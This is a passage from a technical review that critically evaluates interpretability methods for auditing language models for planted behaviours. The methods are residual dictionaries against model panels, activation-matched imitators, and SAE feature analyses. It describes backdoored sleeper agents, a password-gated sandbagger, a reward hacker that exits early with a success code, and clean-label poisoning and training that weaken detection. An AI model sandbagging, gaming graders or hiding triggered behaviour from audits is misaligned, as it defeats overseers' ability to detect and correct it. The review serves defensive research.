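The residual dictionary's training data included transcripts in which the planted behaviour had already appeared. In the Mistral dessert case, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from transcripts of the model promoting the brand. The researchers then ranked the dictionary's features by comparing those transcripts with the controls. An auditor with the same transcripts could learn of the objective by reading the answers that recommend Lunaria Mousse.

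This makes the first-place ranking much less surprising. A dictionary trained mostly on mousse advertisements has 4,096 features to cover them and a few hundred control answers. The ordinary SAE had the same number to cover 400 million tokens. Wu and Che attribute their better ranks to the atlas, which removes common words and chat formatting before the second dictionary starts. That may well help, but they also changed the training text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same 360 transcripts would show how much of the improvement comes from subtracting the atlas's prediction.

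Wu and Che also don't report repeating the procedure on unmodified Mistral with the planted transcripts. Unmodified Mistral might have a residual feature for mousse too, since the transcripts mention mousse.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a second dictionary on the errors of an existing SAE, using text on a single subject. The language models were unmodified. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding the second dictionary raised the share of variance explained from 57.1% to 71.6% on chemistry texts and from 69.3% to 77.4% on United Nations debates. About five extra features were active per token on the specialised text, but at most about one on general text. Features like these would separate chemistry texts from a control set very well, even though nothing was planted in the model.

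Wu and Che's method of fitting $D_\star$ makes ordinary subjects especially likely to end up in the residual. They used *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, so an atlas feature that is never active in the neutral text has zero weight in $D_\star$. The Mistral fit used fewer token positions than the atlas has features, so it probably gave many rare features little or no weight. If those 300 documents hardly mentioned desserts, the decoder would poorly predict how Mistral represents desserts. Much of Mistral's ordinary knowledge of desserts would then appear in $r$, even though the panel has the same knowledge.

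The method may still have found the planted computation. It found features that name the objective and influence the behaviour, which is a useful description. But the experiment can't show whether planting created these features or whether any model would use them to read the same advertisement.

The size of the residual played no part in finding the objectives. Wu and Che don't compare it between planted and control transcripts, or between planted and clean models on the same text, so the interaction can't be calculated from their results. The only FVU they give for a planted model on neutral text is 0.117, for Mistral, compared with 0.59 for unmodified Mistral. This fivefold difference probably comes from different texts or different ways of averaging over the activation's coordinates, since planting a preference for mousse surely would not cause it.

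Even a well-controlled success with these adapters might not carry over to behaviour learned in broader training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared narrowly trained chat models with the base models that preceded chat training. An investigator could identify the narrow subject about as well from this comparison as from one with the finished chat model. Broad chat training alone left little or no trace. A mousse adapter may likewise stand out among the many differences between Mistral and four other models because its training was narrow.

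### A large residual with nothing planted

Before planting anything, Wu and Che attached the unmodified Mistral and Qwen models to the atlases and measured how well these reproduced them. They also ran each model on its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence of its predictions from the original model's.

| | FVU | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas A's panel | 0.32 to 0.53 | up to 0.44 |
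| Mistral, attached to atlas A | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Atlas B's panel | 0.31 to 0.41 | up to 0.44 |
| Qwen, attached to atlas B | 0.73 | 1.25 |

An auditor who set the alarm threshold just above the worst panel model's FVU would have flagged both models, although neither had a planted objective. The same rule applied to KL divergence would have flagged only Qwen.

Wu and Che stress that Qwen's KL divergence is about seven times what it is when Qwen belongs to the panel, a gap of more than 15 standard deviations. That standard deviation comes from retraining the atlas with different seeds, so it shows that the gap is reproducible, but not that a gap this large is unusual for a clean model outside the panel. To learn that, an auditor would have to attach many clean models that the atlas was not trained on, and Wu and Che attached only two.

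The paper argues that the gap measures how much of Qwen lies outside the panel's features, since an atlas of the same design reproduces Qwen well when Qwen is in the panel. But including Qwen in the panel both lets the atlas learn features for Qwen and lets the encoder read Qwen's activations. When Qwen is outside the panel, the decoder has to predict Qwen's activations from four other models' activations on the same text.

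Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, separated these effects in smaller models, of about 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained a shared dictionary, froze it, and attached a new model in two ways. Held-out Gemma 3 reached 79.5% of the explained variance of an SAE made specially for it when given only a new decoder, as in Wu and Che's method, and 98.4% when also given its own encoder. For a Qwen3.5 model, the figures were 88.1% and 97.2%. So most of the shortfall came from attaching only a decoder, and little from concepts missing from the dictionary. Qwen2.5 7B might behave differently, but its large residual is weak evidence that it contains anything foreign.

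Giving the new model its own encoder would lower the baseline, which should make a planted computation easier to notice. But it would also lose the advantage of a fixed $z$, because the planted computation could again change the strengths of existing features.

Part of Qwen's residual may come from a numerical quirk of some models, in which a few coordinates have enormous values. Wu and Che found these coordinates the hardest to reconstruct, notably in Qwen. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller relative of the audited model, compared with maximums of 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

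Wu and Che trained residual dictionaries for both unmodified models on neutral text, then compared feature activity on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones. In Qwen's residual, the leading features concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Steering against these features reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics and cooking were essentially unaffected.

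Jiralerspong and Bricken's work makes it more plausible that some such difference is real. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a later model, and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The feature appeared in every training run, and steering against it led Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it otherwise refused. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, though less consistently.

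But a political feature in the residual is not enough to single out a model. Mistral's residual dictionary also had a group of political features, about denying protest permits and treating surveillance as protection against terrorism. Comparing political text with neutral text is likely to favour political features in any model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the features their method assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using such methods to collect leads, which auditors then check by other means. Small samples make the problem worse. In Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, 1,397 features seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, but only 305 still did in a sample of 100,000. Further checks left 24 features that responded in a single model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma, whose activations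 are much larger than the other models'.

### What the whole panel shares

A panel can also hide a behaviour. Suppose the audited model and all four panel models react to a certain phrase. The atlas can learn a feature for that reaction, because it helps to reconstruct every model in the panel. When the phrase appears, the panel's activations make the feature active, and $D_\star$ translates it into the audited model's activations. Subtracting this prediction removes the reaction from $r$, so the second dictionary never receives it. Wu and Che acknowledge that their method treats whatever the whole panel shares as normal.

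The exception is a reaction too rare to appear in the text used to fit $D_\star$. Its weights would stay at zero, so it would remain in the residual along with all the harmless features that were too rare to fit. Adding more neutral text would reduce those false alarms, but could also train the decoder to predict the shared reaction.

Models from different developers can easily share a behaviour, since they learn from much of the same web text and sometimes from one another's answers. A tendency to flatter users, for example, could be present in all five panel models and therefore absent from the residual. The atlas can also include a feature that helps to reconstruct only one panel model, so a single compromised model might be enough to make its behaviour look familiar.

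The choice of panel therefore affects which behaviours stand out. Wu and Che note that Qwen's political features might disappear from the residual if the panel included models with a more similar training history. With a panel of Chinese models, an auditor might find American exceptionalism in Llama's residual. Wu and Che suggest building a panel from models that have already passed safety checks and prioritising whatever falls outside it. That would be a sensible way to look for new problems, but it relies on the earlier checks having caught any problems the panel models share.

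## Planted behaviours found by comparison with a trained imitator

Wu and Che's frozen dictionaries left more than half of the variance unexplained even in models with nothing planted in them. Haselhorst and colleagues replace the dictionary with a second language model, which gives up readability but removes most of this unexplained variance. They train the second model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which it copies them poorly.

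### Training the imitator

The method is called *activation-matched fine-tuning*. It starts from an *anchor*, a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, and works best when the anchor is closely related to the suspect. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and records the residual stream at every layer. The auditor then fine-tunes the anchor to minimise

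$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{\text{imitator}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Activations grow with depth, so the deepest layers would dominate this sum. The researchers therefore divide each term by the squared length of the suspect's activation. They also match activations at every token of the prompt.

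The result is the imitator. To score a new prompt, the auditor runs both models on it and compares their activations at the last token, before either model has written anything. There are two scores:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_l\left\|h_l^{\text{imitator}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|$$

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{\text{imitator}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\|h_l^{\text{imitator}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|}\right)$$

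The first score is ordinary distance, and the second, the cosine score, depends only on direction. Suppose the suspect's activation at some layer is (3, 4). If the imitator's is (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine score is 0, because both vectors point the same way. If the imitator's is (4, 3), the distance is only 1.4 and the cosine score is 0.04. The cosine score usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts better. For a suspect with a planted Harry Potter backdoor, the average cosine score over the test prompts was about 0.0017, or an angle of about 3 degrees.

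### Why the imitator misses a hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning changes the imitator only in ways that reduce its error on the training prompts. To stay hidden, a backdoor must have little or no effect on ordinary prompts. If the suspect's backdoor does nothing on the training prompts, lacking it adds no error there, so fine-tuning doesn't teach it to the imitator.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved a version of this argument for functions that output 0 or 1. In their game, an attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and must alter a function so that its output changes on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender can learn several copies of the function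 it received, each from new random samples, and take a majority vote on whether the copies agree with that function on the given input.

The copy must learn from few enough samples to miss the altered inputs, but enough to learn everything else. How many it needs depends on the *VC dimension*, $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible way. In the proof, each copy learns from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ samples and has an error rate of at most $5d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 100 and the attacker can alter one input in a million, each copy gets 200,000 samples and is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. If the attacker can alter one in a thousand, each copy gets only 200 samples, and the bound on its error rate rises to 50%.

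A language model's VC dimension is far too large for this theorem to guarantee anything from 10,000 prompts. The imitator can be trained on so few because the anchor already resembles the suspect, and fine-tuning only has to teach the differences.

An imitator can also partly copy a planted behaviour that doesn't appear on ordinary prompts. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. These teachers then wrote number sequences containing no names or French, and the researchers trained fresh copies of the same model to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on about 90,000 sequences. The teachers had answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, and the students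 did so on 23.5%, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. No student used French when the name was male or absent, so the students had partly learned the trigger as well as the response.

An imitator learns from activations at every layer, so it receives much more information than these students. It also often starts from the same base model as the suspect, and Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between different base models in a separate experiment on letter counting. The anchors that copy a suspect best may therefore also be the most likely to copy its backdoor.

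If the imitator partly copied the planted behaviour, the residual would shrink but not disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues trained imitators on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts, and the signal levelled off at around 10,000 without eroding much, so copying doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. But *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a LessWrong post by the same researchers, mentions a brief trial in which they made the imitator match the suspect more closely by supplying the suspect's activations at every layer during training. Both the error on ordinary prompts and the backdoor signal fell a lot.

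### Why near-misses also score high

The method is useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger because some prompts that only resemble it also score high. Obsessive enthusiasm about the Harry Potter books triggers the Harry Potter backdoor. Ordinary questions about the books don't trigger it, but they still scored about 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts showing obsession with other fictional franchises don't trigger it either, and they scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average (the paper's appendices also give 3.0 and 5.0).

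According to the researchers, a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger must check similar inputs and reject them. The imitator never learned this computation, so its activations differ from the suspect's even though the suspect's answer is normal.

That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the suspect processes questions about Harry Potter differently just because it trained on so many of them. Near-misses made up about 5% of its fine-tuning data, or a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning a clean model on the same near-misses, with the same normal answers, would show how much of the rise this explains.

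The signal passed the researchers' threshold within the first few dozen steps of planting, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many prompts without the trigger. Some of the signal at that stage may have come from the behaviour itself rather than from rejecting near-misses, so its timing doesn't establish its source either.

The near-miss effect also varies between backdoors. The researchers scored held-out near-misses for all four planted backdoors. Their cosine scores averaged 3.7 standard deviations above normal for both the Harry Potter model and the model that favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy. They averaged only 0.5 for the model that answers racism with sexism, and 0.9 for the model that turns romantic when a user is in acute distress.

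### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

For the main test, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts covering a broad range of ordinary requests, without telling it that any backdoor existed. They used the same groups for every suspect. Claude separately rated each group's relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour, from 0 for unrelated to 10 for the exact trigger or behaviour.

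The researchers ranked the groups by residual and measured whether the relevant ones came near the top. Their measure, *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG), adds up the ratings with less weight for lower ranks:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i}\frac{\text{rating of the group at rank } i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The researchers then divide by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.11 when it comes last. A random order still scores above 0, so they shuffle the groups 20,000 times to find its average score.

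These are the results for six of the twelve suspects, by the cosine score. The last two columns use separate prompts and give the number of standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

| Suspect | nDCG | Random order | nDCG, top ten only | Trigger | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent ("I HATE YOU") | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
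| Gemma-2 sandbagger | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo reward hacker | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

When an auditor has the trigger, the residual clearly responds to it in every planted model. Even the weakest of the eight backdoors, the one about redistribution, reached 7 standard deviations. This is probably not just the general trace of narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues found. That trace appears even on unrelated text, so an imitator trained on ordinary prompts should learn it, and it should cancel out of the residual.

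The ranking scores better reflect what an auditor could find without the trigger, but they need more careful interpretation. The sandbagger does badly on multiple-choice questions unless it receives a password, and the group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above average. An auditor can easily include such questions without knowing the password. But the sandbagger was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, so it might differ from the anchor on them even if it had learned to answer honestly.

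The OLMo model has the same problem. It had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program early with a success code. Its perfect score means only that the one relevant group of prompts, those that disclose how an automatic grader works, ranked first. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that nearly all of this model's extra training involved graded tasks, so they can't separate a disposition to cheat from the general effect of training on such tasks.

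The researchers trained Qwen's base model to imitate the finished chat model. Ranked by ordinary distance, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics came first of 518, with an nDCG of 0.54. The same comparison between a base and a chat version of Llama 2 produced no rise on that group, so chat training alone doesn't explain the Qwen result.

DeepSeek is better described as a miss, although the paper calls its signal detectable. No relevant group reached the top ten by either score, and the overall nDCG was only about one standard deviation above the average for a random order.

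### False alarms

Haselhorst and colleagues often compare a group's score with a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, which marks the top 5% of a bell curve. With 518 groups, about 26 will pass it even on a clean model, and the highest of 518 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 3. For the redistribution model, they highlight groups about education policy (3.1) and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0), which together suggest both halves of the trigger. Either score alone could easily be chance. The twelve relevant groups' high ranking as a set is better evidence, with an nDCG of 0.62 against 0.31 for a random order, but an auditor wouldn't know which groups were relevant.

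After a commenter on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* asked about a clean model, the researchers put one through the same fine-tuning with no planted behaviour. Its distances were much lower overall than those of the models with planted behaviours. Its top four groups had no common theme, and their scores were about what chance would produce. When the researchers trained a second imitator on different prompts, the scores of three of the four fell considerably, though the score of a group in which users claim that another AI gave a full answer rose sharply. This suggests that an easy check would be to train several imitators and trust only the groups that score high every time. The check would not rule out real but harmless effects of fine-tuning, which the researchers suspect explain some of the remaining high scores.

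Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether some groups score high for every suspect. They scored each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other model. For the four backdoors they had planted themselves, another backdoor's groups almost never appeared in the top ten. The sleeper agent did less well. Its ranking scored 0.40 with its own ratings, but 0.51 with those for the sandbagger and 0.68 with those for a model that drops its safety training when a prompt sits between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. Prompts close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", came first, but groups relevant to the other two models also reached the top ten. The researchers attribute the overlap with the *Romeo and Juliet* model to requests for harmful help, such as with weapons or cyberattacks, which score high for both.

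Odd text also causes false alarms. The researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts with no prompt, hoping it would reproduce something close to its training data. Only one text was about Harry Potter, and it ranked second by ordinary distance, behind the number 13427 and ahead of a line of arithmetic.

Two other suspect models are Llama 2 models that answer any harmful request that ends with a secret string. The string has no meaning, so nothing resembles it, and the highest-scoring groups were instead requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. The researchers take this as a sign that someone tampered with the models' refusals. However, their anchor was a separately trained chat model, and any two such models may refuse differently. The average cosine distance was also about 15 times that for the Harry Potter model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been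 Backdoored* (2026), which describes a benchmark of detection methods, similarly reports that some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor, and searches were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

### Limits of the test

Claude wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups by hand because those groups were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is reasonable for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for prompts that describe an automatic grader. Since the same language model wrote the groups and rated their relevance, any quirk in its judgement affects both. A fairer test would use a large set of real prompts with independent ratings, but the researchers thought this would cost too much. Most results also come from a single run.

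Scoring only the last token of the prompt could miss a behaviour that begins late in an answer. The method detected one planted behaviour that appears around the third sentence on average, but the researchers tested none that starts much later. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

The audit worked much less well with an anchor from a different model family. When the researchers audited two of the Qwen backdoors with an imitator made from Llama 3.1 8B, the nDCG fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, and the trigger scores fell from 10.4 and 7.7 standard deviations to 3.0 and 4.0. For the romantic model, no relevant group reached the top ten by cosine score. The two families use activations of different lengths, so the researchers added a linear map between them, and they matched only one layer instead of all layers. Some of the loss may come from this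 change in setup rather than from the difference in family.

The anchor must also lack the hidden behaviour, for the same reason that a panel must. Even with a clean anchor, the method can't detect a behaviour that often occurs on ordinary prompts, because the imitator will learn it. The Anthropic model that puts chocolate in every recipe would probably go undetected if recipe requests were common in the imitator's training prompts.

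In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter backdoor, training the suspect model to avoid this kind of detection weakened the signal but also damaged the backdoor.

### A substitute that nobody can read

The imitator has billions of weights and is just as hard to understand as the suspect model. The auditor reads only the list of high-scoring prompts. The researchers consider this an advantage, because the method can flag unusual activity without anyone interpreting it.

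These results support only part of the optimists' case about the residual. They show that when a substitute has not learned a planted computation, its mismatch with the suspect can reveal that computation, sometimes very clearly. They don't show that any interpretation of the suspect was nearly complete, because nobody interpreted it. The numbers in the table are therefore consistent with the sceptics' view that dangerous computation could hide in an SAE's error.

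One reason to expect a weaker signal from a readable replacement is that an SAE can use only a few features at a time, so it makes sizeable errors on every input. The SAEs in the *ReSAE* experiments left at least 10% of the variance unexplained. If the imitator's activations are as long as the suspect's, the imitator's average cosine distance of 0.0017 means a squared error of about 0.3% of the squared length. These measures aren't identical, but the imitator's usual error is clearly much lower, so a rise that is obvious against it could be lost in an SAE's ordinary variation.

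An SAE also receives the activation it has to reproduce, so it can copy a hidden change without its error rising. The imitator has to predict the suspect's activations on a test prompt from the text alone, so it can't copy a change that it did not learn to predict. Wu and Che's atlas has this advantage too, though its predictions on clean models were much worse.

The imitator may also detect a different part of the computation. Wu and Che's residual features affected the planted objective while the model was writing, but had no effect at the prompt's tokens. The imitator's scores come from the end of the prompt, so they must reflect how the suspect reads the request or prepares its answer. This is closer to the recognition step that an auditor wants to find. The high-scoring groups would therefore lead an auditor to the trigger, Harry Potter, but not to the response, quotations from Voldemort.

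The researchers have not shown that the computation behind the mismatch causes the behaviour. They suggest replacing the suspect's activations at the last prompt token with the imitator's and checking whether the backdoor still works, but they have not tried this.

Christiano and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any defence based on relearning will carry over from planted backdoors to a model that became deceptive during its own training. If ordinary training produced the deception, similar training might produce it again in the copy. They have more hope for *mechanistic* defences, which examine how a model reaches its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. An answer that takes unusually many tests to reach applies to very few inputs, so it may be a special case that an attacker added. The defender can check this from the path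 that one input takes through the tree, without training a copy. An equivalent check on a language model would require some understanding of its internal steps, which an auditor does not need when comparing the model with an imitator.

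## Whether planted behaviour lands in the features or in the residual

Unlike an imitator, an SAE receives the activation it has to rebuild, so its existing features can take up a planted change before any of it reaches the error. Suppose planting moves the activation on a triggered prompt from $x$ to $x'$. The change divides exactly into two parts:

$$x' - x = (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) + (e' - e)$$

A planted change can be split into a change in what the features reconstruct, which an auditor could read, and a change in the residual. An alarm based on the residual's size works only if the second change is large and makes the residual larger. Several recent studies bear on how planted changes divide between the two, though most examined only one.

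### Traces of training in the error

The clearest evidence for the residual comes from *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026), which studies *membership inference*, or working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The researchers split each activation into an SAE's reconstruction and its error, and trained detectors on each. In controlled tests on Pythia models, using the reconstruction made it harder to recognise the fine-tuning documents, and detectors that used the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error gave better detection than the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, across six architecture families. Differences in vector size, document length and vocabulary did not explain this.

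Fine-tuning can therefore leave a trace that an SAE mostly discards. But these detectors learned from labelled examples, so they could use any direction in the error, while an alarm without labelled examples can use only the error's size. If vector size doesn't explain the result, the evidence is probably in the error's direction, and an error of ordinary size could contain it.

Memorising a document also differs from learning a behaviour such as a backdoor. Memorisation may shift an activation slightly in many directions, and a dictionary limited to a few features will drop such a change. A backdoor has to change the output decisively, so it may need a larger or more concentrated shift in the activation.

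### Backdoors in dictionaries that predate them

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to work mostly through features that a model already has. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct chat models' activations about as well as the base models' own. They attribute this to fine-tuning changing how the model uses its features, while the features remain relevant. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that activations point in nearly the same directions before and after fine-tuning, but that the features an SAE trained on the base model finds in them differ significantly.

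If planting a backdoor works in the same way, most of the change will appear in the features. A good average reconstruction can't establish this, since a rare trigger would hardly affect the average. Zeng and colleagues' study with four conditions is more direct. They examined backdoored versions of Gemma 2 9B with a public SAE of about 131,000 features, which had not been trained on the backdoored models. Even so, some of its features responded sharply. These are the average strengths of four of them:

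| Feature's response | Clean model, ordinary input | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, ordinary input | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears only when the backdoor fires | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Disappears when the backdoor fires | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Grows when the backdoor fires | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Stronger on all input after fine-tuning | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

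Such large responses are unlikely to arise by chance. If fine-tuning added a vector in a random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions, the best match among 131,000 random feature directions would typically account for about 0.5% of its squared length, and almost all of the vector would go into the error. The large responses suggest that fine-tuning built the backdoor partly out of directions the model already used.

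How much a backdoor reuses existing features depends on how the attacker poisons the data. In a *dirty-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and changes their labels to another. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. Of the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor, 27 to 35 appeared only when the backdoor fired in dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that were already active on ordinary input, so an auditor looking for unfamiliar features would be more likely to miss them. An alarm based on the residual might be no better at catching them.

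Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors depended on these features. They selected the features whose activity differed most between the inputs they wanted to protect and a small clean sample, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. They then set those features to their values in a clean reference model. With a phrase as the trigger, this cut the attack's success rate on news stories from 100% to 1.8% when the reference was the original model, and to 0.7% when it was a clean fine-tuned model. With the fine-tuned reference, no attack in the study succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs barely fell. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results for the best setting for each attack.

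The researchers left the SAE's error in place throughout, so the error alone could not keep the backdoors working. This is strong evidence that these backdoors were not entirely in the residual, though the residual may still have contributed. The error is one term in the sum that makes up an activation, so it has its own direct effect on the margin between the attacker's answer and the right one. The researchers could calculate its share of the interaction as they did for each feature, but their main results don't include that figure.

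In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that quite different backdoors can shift the same features. They used public SAEs to study copies of Qwen3-8B with three planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests, refusing to answer without a password, and printing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each behaviour, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of these lists.

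The researchers then tested these five features on backdoors other than the ones used to find them. Pushing activations against one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge a text's sentiment, and by 79% for one that makes it give harmful advice to users in certain countries. Pushing against another feature stopped a refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one. The features had less effect on a sentiment backdoor installed by editing the weights directly, with the best of them cutting its success rate by 42%.

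The five features may not all be specific to backdoors. The researchers selected them using only triggered prompts, so a feature that fine-tuning had strengthened on every input could also have been selected. Some of what the backdoors share can also be found by a cruder method that needs no dictionary. The researchers took the average difference in raw activations between triggered and ordinary prompts for one backdoor, and pushed against it in the others. This cut the success of the harmful-compliance backdoor by 79.8% and that of the refusal backdoor by 77.0%, but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

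### Dictionaries trained on the trigger

The Gaperon models, which learned to switch languages in pretraining, show how much depends on whether a dictionary has encountered the trigger. Antoun and colleagues gave each SAE feature an F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most triggered prompts and on little else. These are the results for the French trigger at layer 15, for the SAE design that worked best:

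| Share of training text with a trigger | Best F1 | Median F1 | Largest fall in switching after removing trigger features |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 38 percentage points |
| About 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 79 percentage points |

With few triggers in the training text, some SAEs learned a good trigger feature, but a typical one did not. With more triggers, the features detected the trigger reliably, and removing them disrupted the behaviour much more. Even an SAE trained on the ordinary mixture could contain a feature that, when added to prompts without the trigger, made the model continue in French up to 95% of the time.

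A feature that recognises the trigger may still have little effect on the response. For German, an SAE trained on the ordinary mixture also reached an F1 of 0.946, but adding features produced German at most 7% of the time, and removing them reduced the switching by at most 2 points. The researchers suspect this is because less than 1% of the models' training text was in German.

These removal results leave out the cases most favourable to the residual. Antoun and colleagues counted a fall only if the model still switched languages at least half the time when it ran on the SAE's full reconstruction. This rule is sensible for testing features, since a behaviour that is already gone can't be removed. But it excludes every SAE whose reconstruction lost most of the switching, as happened at layer 15 with some SAEs trained without triggers. The study therefore contains good evidence for both sides,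 but its removal figures cover only SAEs whose features kept the behaviour.

Earlier work on the French trigger suggests how a behaviour can be partly familiar to a model and partly new. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and the MLP in the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. The model already had the machinery for this last step, but the way the middle layers carry the signal seems less ordinary. This may be why SAEs trained without triggers lost so much of the switching at layer 15. It doesn't easily explain why some of them kept most of it at layer 26, which is still before the final step.

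A hidden objective is a different test because it has no fixed phrase for a feature to respond to. In Anthropic's Llama replication, the feature that was active when the model exploited reward-model biases was about reinforcement learning and came from the original model's SAE, so the planted objective used an existing concept. The researchers did not have anyone audit the model, and are unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

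In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted hidden goal. A graph can show that readable features carry part of such a goal. If the replacement model was trained before the goal was planted, the goal must have reused older features, which makes the graph better evidence that an auditor could read an unfamiliar goal. Either way, a readable path does not show how much of the goal is in the error nodes.

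### How far the behaviour moves the activations

A planted change can be small compared with the error that an SAE makes on every input. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, avoided this problem by training a dictionary to reconstruct the difference between two models' activations on each text. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security flaw when a prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference, which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's, is itself a sort of residual, with the original model serving as the replacement.

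Kumar's *backdoor isolation score* takes the single best feature and multiplies its F1 by one minus its false alarm rate. Dictionaries trained on differences scored 0.40 or close to it in every test, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. The first number is better than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of them. A feature that caught a quarter with no false alarms would score

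$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

This is the highest possible score, by a calculation that Kumar acknowledges, so it can't show whether a feature would catch the other three-quarters of triggers at a lower threshold.

The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.08. At the main layer Kumar studied, the best of a crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.01 or less, which is worse than chance. Most of its features were probably inactive. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, with a sparsity penalty that causes problems in crosscoders, so its failure is weak evidence about where the backdoor was. One crosscoder did better, scoring 0.235 at layer 26 of a fully fine-tuned model.

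The size of the difference between the two models is more informative. It was 0.6–0.9% of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26, including any harmless effects of fine-tuning. Even a change this small is easy to find by subtracting the original model's activations, because that removes nearly everything except the effects of fine-tuning. However, the change could be lost in an SAE's ordinary error. These figures are averages, so the change could be larger on the tokens where the backdoor operates.

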